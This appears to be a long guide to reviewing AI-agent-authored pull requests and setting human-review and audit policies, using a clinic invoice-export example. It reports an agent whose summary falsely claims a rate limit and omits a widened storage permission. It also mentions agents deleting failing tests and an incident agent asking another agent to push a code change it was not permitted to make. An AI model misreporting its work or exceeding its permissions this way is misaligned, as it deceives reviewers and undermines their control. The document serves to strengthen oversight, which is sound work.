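The checks take seconds and can save a reviewer from studying unfinished work. They are based on the mismatches the researchers found, but the study did not test whether they help reviewers. The clinic's PR passes all three checks despite its false claim and omission.

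### GitHub's ten-minute order

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* also starts with the file list. It divides ten minutes among six tasks:

1. Use the file list and the size of the diff to decide how deep the review should go.
2. Check changes to the automated tests and build settings before reading any application code.
3. Search the code base for existing versions of any new helper functions.
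4. Trace the most important change from input to output.
5. Check security boundaries if the PR touches untrusted input or an automated workflow that calls a language model.
6. Ask for evidence, including a test that fails on the old code.

GitHub's advice, written by an employee, is to block any PR that weakens the automatic checks until someone justifies the change. Examples include removing or skipping a test and lowering the required test coverage, which is the share of the code that the tests run. The advice is sensible because an agent that can't make a test pass may delete it, but there is no reported evaluation of whether following the advice works.

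The order has two gaps for someone checking a summary. It leaves out comparing the description with the diff in either direction. Its security step also covers only some kinds of change, so a reviewer who followed it literally might never open the clinic's storage policy. Adding files that control permissions, storage and network access to the second task would close that gap.

### Check each claim against its evidence

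The reviewer now splits the summary into claims and looks for evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The endpoint exports a month's invoices as a CSV file | `export.py` selects the invoices and builds the file, and `routes.py` gives it an address | Supported |
| Only billing staff can use it | The only route to the function checks for the billing role, and a passing unit test confirms that it refuses a receptionist | Supported |
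| The file leaves out diagnosis codes | `columns.py` lists the 11 columns, with no diagnosis codes | Supported |
| It writes every export to the audit log | `export.py` writes the log entry before it sends the file, and stops if that fails | Supported |
| It limits each user to ten exports an hour | The limit is only in `limits.test.yaml`, and the production settings have no limit for this address | False |
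| Saving the copy works end to end | The test program skipped all three tests that would show this | Unverifiable |

A reviewer can easily accept the claim about the limit by mistake. Searching the diff for "limit" turns up a line that sets ten exports an hour for each user, which matches the summary. But the claim also implies that the limit applies to the clinic's real users, and that depends on the production settings. The PR does not change those settings, so they do not appear in the diff, and the reviewer has to open `limits.production.yaml` separately.

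The support for splitting the summary comes from automatic checkers such as MCeT, which found more problems when it also checked a diagram piece by piece, but people may not benefit in the same way. The best support for evidence links is the earlier experiment in which analysts who said they had used a diagram's links gave much better evidence for their answers.

A reviewer can also ask an AI tool to supply the links. Luke (2026), a security consultant, describes how he does this in *Leveling Up Secure Code Reviews with Claude Code*. His instructions require file paths, the exact lines used as evidence, and a confidence level for each conclusion. "High" means direct evidence in the code, "medium" means the conclusion depends on code the model hasn't seen, and "low" means speculation.

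Even with these instructions, one of the tool's data-flow summaries named the wrong database, Neo4j instead of PostgreSQL. Luke's background notes for the model said the application used both, so the error may have come from the notes. To check a claim about a database, the reviewer should therefore follow the link to the code or settings that open the connection, rather than rely on a document that describes it.

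The reviewer checks claims about tests against the test log. In the clinic's case, the log for the latest commit shows "52 passed, 3 skipped", with "no storage credentials" as the reason for the skips. The tests that ran did not check the connection to the storage company. The claim might still be true, so the reviewer marks it as unverifiable.

The reviewer also needs to know what the passing tests check. GitHub's request for a test that fails on the old code works well for a bug fix, but any test of a new endpoint will fail on code that doesn't have the endpoint. For a new feature, it is better to remove the control temporarily and see whether a test fails. If the receptionist test still passes after the role check is removed, it doesn't test that check.

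Some reviewers read the tests before the main code. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a controlled experiment in which people who did this found the same proportion of defects in the main code as those who didn't, and more in the tests. Reading the tests first therefore seems reasonable when the summary relies heavily on them.

### Go back from the diff to the summary

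For the reverse pass, the reviewer goes down the file list and looks for a sentence in the summary that explains each file. The documentation and sample invoices don't need one. The files under `src` match the claims about the endpoint, its users, the columns and the audit log, but nothing in the summary explains `storage/policy.yaml`.

The agent probably made the change because the export saves its copies in a new folder, `exports/`, which the old rule did not cover. It could have added that folder to the rule, but it gave the billing service access to every folder instead. The same file store holds scanned referral letters and the nightly backups. An attacker who took over the billing service could now read all of them, or overwrite the backups.

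Checking only file names can miss an unrelated edit inside a file that the summary mentions, so the reviewer repeats the check for each block of changed lines in `export.py` and `routes.py`. None of the experiments described here measures how many omissions people catch this way. The best support again comes from MCeT, which found more of the known problems by working from the requirements to the diagram than the other way around.

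### Trace the boundary crossings from both ends

The agent's diagram shows the browser, the billing service and a box called "Invoice storage". Three arrows cross a trust boundary. The reviewer checks the sending and receiving ends of each arrow, then looks for crossings missing from the diagram.

| Flow | In the diagram? | Sending end | Receiving end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser to billing service: chosen month | Yes, with the label "billing role, rate limited" | Any browser can send a request | The code checks the role, but production has no limit |
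| Billing service to browser: invoice file | Yes | The code sends 11 columns | Only the browser that made the request gets the file |
| Billing service to file store: copy of the file | Yes | The code saves to `exports/` | The new rule accepts files in every folder |
| File store to billing service: any stored file | No | The new rule allows reading from every folder | The export code does not read any files |

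The code at the sending end of the third flow looks harmless because it saves one file in one folder. The problem is visible only in the storage rule at the other end, which allows far more than the code needs. By checking what the same rule allows for reading, the reviewer finds the missing fourth arrow.

A diagram of what the new code does can correctly leave out that arrow, since the export never reads from the file store. A security engineer still needs to see the arrow because an attacker can use every permission the billing service has, including those its code doesn't use. The name "Invoice storage" makes the omission harder to notice because it suggests that the box contains only invoices. The team could add a dashed arrow labeled "can read all files", but a narrower rule would remove the risk.

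The "rate limited" label repeats the summary's false claim. The agreement between the two is not independent evidence, because the same agent produced both.

The recommendation to trace from both ends has not been tested directly. Luke similarly follows untrusted input from where it enters the system to where it can do harm, such as a database query. GitHub recommends tracing only the most important path, which would leave some of the clinic's crossings unchecked. If a diagram has too many crossings to trace, the review needs more time or the PR needs to be split.

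### Mark the unknowns and ask a person

After these checks, the reviewer cannot answer three questions from the code:

- Does saving to the file store work? Running the skipped tests would settle this.
- Why does the billing service need access to every folder? The person who gave the agent the task may know.
- Does the storage company's live account already use the new rule? Whoever manages the account can check.

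Writing down what would settle each question separates "I couldn't find a problem" from "I checked this and it works" and gives the next person something specific to do. Asking the agent is a poor substitute because its answer may repeat the original mistake.

Someone also has to take responsibility, and GitHub's position is that this is the developer who presses "Merge". A review by an AI tool doesn't change that. Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* describes Copilot's reviews as advisory and explains that they don't count toward required approvals.

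The person who gave the agent the task is the obvious one to ask about intent, but is not an independent reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that 40.1 percent of agent-authored PRs were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent figure for human-authored PRs was 21.5 percent. The paper also found that the share of merged agent-authored PRs with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, close to the rate for human-authored ones.

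Whether the second trend is reassuring depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' PRs had more independent review than human ones if they counted the developer who started the agent as independent, and less if they didn't. For the clinic's PR, the reviewer asks Ben, who gave the agent the task, and Marta, who manages the file store. The reviewer asks Ben whether the billing service has to read referral letters, because "Is this okay?" would be too easy to answer without looking.

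### Approve, return or escalate

The reviewer can approve a PR when every important claim has evidence, the summary or a named person accounts for every sensitive change, and no open question affects security. If the author can fix the problems, the reviewer returns the PR to the author. If the decision belongs to someone else, such as whether an outside company may hold a new kind of patient data, the reviewer escalates it.

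The clinic's reviewer returns the PR with this comment:

> Please fix three things before we merge. First, the limit of ten exports an hour is only in `config/limits.test.yaml`, and production has no limit for this endpoint. Please add one and test it. Second, `storage/policy.yaml` now lets the billing service read and write the whole file store, including referral letters and backups. The description doesn't mention this, and the diagram has no arrow from storage to billing. Please restore the old rule and add write access to `exports/` only. If the service needs more, please explain why here. Third, the latest run skipped all three storage tests because it had no credentials. Please run them after fixing the rule and link the log. Ben, you set this task, so please confirm what access the export needs. Marta, can you check that the new rule isn't live yet? I also checked the endpoint, the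 billing role, the columns and the audit log, and have no changes to request there.

The order of the last two fixes matters because the storage tests could pass under the wide rule even if the export would fail under the narrow one. The comment also records which claims the reviewer has checked, so a second reviewer doesn't have to start again.

When the agent pushes its fixes, the reviewer looks at every file that changed since the last review, not just the files named in the comment. The reviewer also rechecks the description and diagram, since either may still describe the old version. If Ben replies that the service does need to read every folder, the reviewer refers the question to a security engineer.

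A reviewer may need to return a very large PR before reviewing it in full. GitHub recommends asking for a smaller PR if the current one touches more than five unrelated files, if the reviewer can't describe its purpose in one sentence, or if it has no plan or description. Asking the author to split the work is fairer at this point than after several rounds of comments.

### What a reviewer can shorten

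For a 20-line PR, these steps probably take as long as reading everything, so the reviewer should just read the whole diff and then check the summary against it. In the invoice PR, the reviewer reads 149 of the 760 changed lines closely, about a fifth, and skims the tests, sample data and documentation for anything unexpected. The reviewer spends some of the saved time on material outside the diff, such as the production settings and the test log. Without that material, reading every line of the diff would not have exposed the false claim about the limit.

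None of the studies described here timed this procedure, so how long it takes is unknown. The steps don't have to be done in a fixed order. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes how expert reviewers choose their strategies opportunistically. The magazine Horizons reports an experiment by Wurzel Gonçalves with 70 participants, in which a step-by-step checklist helped inexperienced reviewers find errors in simple code. For complex code, a simple checklist that let them move around freely worked better. A reviewer can therefore follow a lead in `export.py` straight away, as long as they have completed every step by the end.

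The reviewer can save time on low-risk changes. For example, if a PR corrects the wording of appointment reminders in 27 translation files, the reviewer can read two or three files, check the rest for changed web addresses, and skip the diagram if no flow has changed. The reviewer doesn't need an evidence link for every claim about wording. Automated tests can also replace some of the reading, and *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that replaces human review of some changes with automated validation.

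Some checks should stay in full for every PR that a person reviews:

- reading the complete file list, including files that GitHub has collapsed because of their length
- opening every changed file that controls permissions, secrets, storage, network access or the automatic checks
- matching each changed file with the summary
- confirming that the test log belongs to the latest commit and looking for skipped tests
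- tracing any new or changed flow across a trust boundary

The reviewer also has to judge the risk from the files. The title "Add invoice export" and the summary both make the PR look like a routine feature, and the most dangerous change is only two lines long. A team that sets the level of review based on the title, the description or the number of changed lines could put this PR in its lowest risk tier.

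## Deciding how much human review to require, and auditing it

Few teams have time to review every PR this thoroughly, so they have to decide which changes a person must read, then measure how many errors get through in the rest. Some companies let AI reviewers approve low-risk changes and have people check a sample, while others require a person to review every change. Most published results come from companies describing their own systems, and these companies count reverts and review comments rather than false summaries or wrong diagrams.

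### Companies that sort changes by risk

At Anthropic, where Claude writes about 80 percent of the merged code, the sorting starts at the design stage. Clinton describes a tool that compares a project's design document with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and lists possible weaknesses. Once the security team trusted the tool's risk ratings, it let other teams approve their own launches if the tool rated them low-risk. If the tool's description of a system is wrong, the system may therefore launch without a security engineer looking at it. For example, if the clinic's design document left out the nightly backup to the storage company, the tool might miss the riskiest part of the project and rate it low-risk. The tool also consults Anthropic's index of internal knowledge, which reduces this danger.

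For code, several AI agents with narrow tasks review each PR alongside conventional scanners. Anthropic divides its code base by risk and reserves human review for regulated or critical code, while Claude can approve changes to the rest. The system logs the reasons for each approval, and people review a sample weighted towards risky changes. New review agents start in shadow mode, where a person has to approve their comments. Staff also test the agents by trying to slip malicious changes past them.

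Clinton argues that narrow agents don't share blind spots. This is doubtful if they run on the same model, since even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Giving each agent one task may still help it search more thoroughly for one kind of problem.

Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, describe a similar system at Vercel, a web-hosting company. A language model reads each PR's diff, title and description and rates its risk as high or low. Changes to logins, payments, security or infrastructure should get a high rating, which requires human review. Low-risk PRs can merge without review. PRs that change 100 or more files, or any file with a designated owner, always go to a person, whatever the model's rating.

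The model must quote lines from the diff before it gives a rating, which limits the influence of a misleading description. But it defaults to "low" when it finds no evidence of risk, and it rated only 92 percent of security PRs as high-risk. It could miss a change like the clinic's two-line edit to the storage rule. If the clinic gave the `storage/` folder a designated owner, the change would go to a person whatever rating the model gave. Configuration files should have this protection as much as code. Meta (2025), which uses a model to score the risk of code changes, is extending the method to configuration because configuration changes cause many of its serious incidents.

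Vercel introduced its system in three phases. At first the model rated PRs without affecting them, and the team spent about three weeks comparing the ratings with its own and revising the prompt. Next, engineers could see the ratings and dispute them. The system began approving PRs only in the third phase. Before starting, the team agreed to stop if more than 5.1 percent of PRs were later reverted (three times the usual rate), if rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or if engineers turned against the system.

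### Rules that require a person

GitLab's *Code Review Guidelines* require at least one maintainer to approve every merge request, and nobody who wrote part of the change can approve it. For a small, simple change, the author can skip the first reviewer and go straight to a maintainer, so lower-risk changes can have fewer reviewers. Changes to logins, permissions, or the files that instruct AI tools need approval from named teams. A maintainer who approves a change shares responsibility for it and may be called in if it causes an incident.

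GitLab is also testing AI security reviews that run without a person, as described in its *Automated MR Security Reviewer*. For now the findings are advisory, and a person must validate each one before anybody acts on it. The tool sometimes reports flaws in code that doesn't exist. GitLab has no built-in way to require extra human approvals for AI-written changes, according to the feature request *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits*.

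The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, calls for every AI-generated change to have a human owner and approval from a developer who has reviewed and understood it. Approval by an AI tool can't replace the developer's. OWASP also tells reviewers to read every changed file and never approve a PR from its description alone. Agents often edit files outside their task, and reviewers focused on the task miss those edits. OWASP calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work, but gives no figures.

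Open-source projects often require one person to review AI output but don't require a second reviewer. In August 2026, the developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, voted on eight proposals about AI. Under the winning text, in its *General Resolution* (2026), Debian expects contributors to understand, review and test AI output before they include it. The text doesn't require another reviewer, and it encourages disclosure of AI use without requiring it. OpenSSL, which makes a widely used encryption library, does not permit submissions that no human has reviewed.

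Some projects' rules also cover generated text. webpack's *AI Usage Policy* requires contributors to read all generated code and text, which would include a PR description, before asking anyone else to review it. The digital-rights group EFF requires people to write comments and documentation themselves.

A rule that contributors must check their own work should stop many careless submissions, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that the contributor shares with the agent. In the clinic's invoice PR, Ben could read every line and still think it reasonable for the billing service to open every folder. GitLab's rule would at least require review by someone who hadn't requested the change.

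### What the companies' results measure

Clinton reports that 54 percent of Anthropic's PRs now get substantive review comments, up from 16 percent. He also estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

These are the company's own figures, given without a method or sample size. The rise in comments could reflect worse code or better review, and it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewers miss. The estimate about past incidents comes from looking back at known bugs, and it implies that about two-thirds would still have got through. Neither figure measures the accuracy of summaries or diagrams, and an agent can find a bug in the code but leave a false description uncorrected.

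Clinton also cites results from Intercom, which makes customer-service software. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI approves over 19 percent of the company's PRs with no human reviewer. Downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35 percent while deployments doubled. One of Intercom's review agents checks whether the diff matches the PR's stated intent, which is close to checking the summary, but Intercom gives no results for that check. Intercom's first pilot had no reverts in just over 100 PRs, but with a sample that small, the true revert rate could still be almost 3 percent.

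At Vercel, 671 low-risk PRs merged without review, and the team reverted none. Phamous and colleagues put the upper limit on the true revert rate at 0.6 percent. Of the 513 low-risk PRs that people reviewed, the team reverted two, or 0.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.1 to 1.4 percent. The comparison is reassuring, but it can't show that review makes no difference, because engineers chose which PRs to have reviewed and reverts were too rare in both groups to reveal a small effect.

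Reverts are also a poor measure of false summaries and hidden security flaws, because a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem. A false sentence in a description seldom breaks anything, and the clinic's wide storage rule would work normally until an attacker used it.

### Review under a mandate to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to review when output rises quickly. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged PRs per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 PRs by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company took no part in the analysis.

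| Measure | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly PRs per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| PRs with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| PRs with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| PRs that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| PRs with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of PRs grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If the percentages start from the same period as the totals, the number of PRs without any human review grew about ninefold. The number with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds. People therefore did more reviewing, but it covered a smaller share of the changes.

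The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that many defects don't lead to a revert and that long-term problems may not have appeared yet. The company's experience is also atypical because it put no limit on AI spending.

AI-labelled PRs were about 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. That may be only because people usually make the reverts, whether a person or AI wrote the faulty code. Intercom claims a revert rate of 0.53 percent for AI-written backend code and 5.39 percent for human-written code, but it doesn't explain how it counted, so its figures could have the same problem. Intercom's account and the paper by He et al. may also describe the same company, so they are not clearly independent evidence. He et al. don't name their company, but Intercom also describes a goal to double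 productivity, set by its technology chief in the same year.

Close reading of PRs may be declining more widely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 merged PRs per quarter. About 80 percent of the PRs without detectable AI use had a formal review by another person, and this share held steady. The rate for AI PRs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of PR, including those with no sign of AI.

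### The case for automated review with sampling

Supporters of automated approval argue that compulsory human review already does little for many changes. Before Phamous and colleagues changed the process at Vercel, people approved more than half of the PRs without comment, and 18 percent within five minutes. During the trial, one rollback followed an incident caused by a change that the model had rated high-risk and a human reviewer had approved. Intercom points out that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused a past outage.

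Automation can also leave people more time for risky changes. At Vercel, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 PRs a week to just over five. Large high-risk PRs got their first review after 9.0 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 percent. Part of that rise may come from the risk explanations the model posted on each PR, which showed reviewers what to look for. A shorter queue still helps reviewers who report pressure to hurry.

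An AI reviewer can also trace the effects of a change further through the code than most people have time to. For example, Intercom's agent objected to a seemingly harmless one-line text edit because the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

None of this establishes that automated review finds more serious defects than people do. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong. To compare automated and human review, a company would have to give both the same set of changes containing known errors.

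### The case for a person on every change

Supporters of compulsory human review first argue from accountability, since an AI tool can't accept responsibility for a breach. GitLab's maintainers have a reason to read carefully because they may have to deal with the consequences. But accountability doesn't strictly require a second reader. At Intercom, the engineer who ships a change must watch it go live and answer for the outcome, even when an AI approved it.

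The understanding that developers gain from reviewing code is harder to replace. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 articles and online discussions by practitioners, some of whom fear "cognitive debt", in which developers stop building that understanding. The study shows what practitioners believe and doesn't measure the effect, but the concern is worth taking seriously for security diagrams because only someone who knows the system can tell that an arrow is missing. If nobody at the clinic reads the changes to the backup job, the staff will eventually fail to notice when a diagram leaves out the storage company.

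Required human review can also stop behaviour that the designers of an automated process didn't expect. Anthropic had an incident-response agent that was permitted to read logs and post messages but not to change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent to push a fix, and human review stopped the change. Clinton concluded that a team must count access to other agents as part of an agent's permissions.

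The argument for compulsory review is much weaker if reviewers approve changes without reading them, because the approval then adds a name to the record without adding any understanding. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the effect of AI depends on the expertise of a team's reviewers and how the team organises review. A sensible policy would give every change a named owner, require a second person to review changes involving permissions, secrets or data that crosses a trust boundary, and review a sample of the rest. Whether that is enough for a particular team depends on its error rate, which an audit can estimate.

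### How many outputs to check

Suppose auditors at the clinic pick 300 generated summaries at random, compare each with its diff and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of a clean sample of n summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

For 300 summaries, the bound is about 1 percent. To get it down to 0.1 percent, the auditors would need about 3,000 clean summaries.

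The calculation assumes that the auditors notice every error. If they notice only a share c, the bound becomes 3 / (cn). Auditors who notice half of the errors can rule out only rates above about 2 percent, and they need 600 clean summaries to lower that bound to 1 percent. If auditors skim the way busy reviewers do, a clean sample may therefore be very weak evidence of a low error rate. Auditors also need a written definition of an error, including which omissions count.

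For diagrams, counting whole diagrams is better than counting arrows, because one misunderstanding can produce several wrong arrows. If errors within a diagram have a correlation of 0.2, 300 arrows from 20 diagrams give as much information as about 79 independent arrows. If the audit found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would then be 3.8 percent instead of 1 percent.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

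The auditors can estimate their catch rate, c, by planting known errors in some of the outputs. If they find 14 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 48 to 85 percent. In the clean audit of 300 summaries, a 70 percent catch rate gives an upper bound of about 1.4 percent, and the bound ranges from about 1.2 to 2.1 percent across the interval. Planting 100 errors and finding 70 would narrow the interval to about 60 to 78 percent.

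The 14 errors caught could include all ten planted false claims but only four of the ten planted omissions, a serious weakness that the average would hide. A team therefore needs to record results for each type separately and plant enough of both, in diagrams as well as summaries.

The same test works for both ordinary reviewers and AI reviewers, and it resembles Anthropic's attempts to slip malicious changes past its agents. The result is probably too optimistic if the planted errors are cruder than real ones or if reviewers know they are being tested. If the team plants errors in code, it also needs an automated check that stops those PRs from merging.

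### Correcting a sample that favours risky changes

A purely random sample contains few risky changes, so it makes sense to audit a larger share of those. The auditors then have to correct for the oversampling when they estimate the overall error rate. Suppose the clinic's software team has 10,000 summaries and audits 300, two-thirds of them from high-risk PRs.

| | High-risk PRs | Low-risk PRs |
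|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 500 | 9,500 |
| Audited summaries | 200 | 100 |
| Errors found | 10 | 1 |
| Error rate in the sample | 5% | 1% |
| Summaries represented by each audited one | 2.5 | 95 |
| Estimated errors in the whole group | 25 | 95 |

Dividing the 11 errors by 300 gives 3.7 percent, which is far too high because the sample contains so many risky changes. The correct method weights each group's error rate by its share of all the summaries:

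overall rate = (500 / 10,000) × 5% + (9,500 / 10,000) × 1% = 1.2%

That is 120 wrong summaries. If the auditors catch 70 percent of errors in each group, the estimate rises to about 171, or 1.7 percent.

The weighted estimate depends heavily on the single error found in the low-risk group, which accounts for 95 of the 120 estimated errors. With one error in 100 summaries, the true rate in that group could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 5.4 percent. Sampling risky changes more heavily therefore gives a better estimate for the group that matters most, but a worse one for the total. The 3 / n rule applies only within each group, so finding no errors in 300 summaries from this sample would not put the overall bound at 1 percent.

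The auditors need to keep checking some low-risk PRs at random, because the sorting system marks dangerous changes as low-risk when it fails to recognise them. If the one low-risk error were an undisclosed change to the storage rule, the team would have to correct the sorting rule and recheck earlier PRs that changed the same files.
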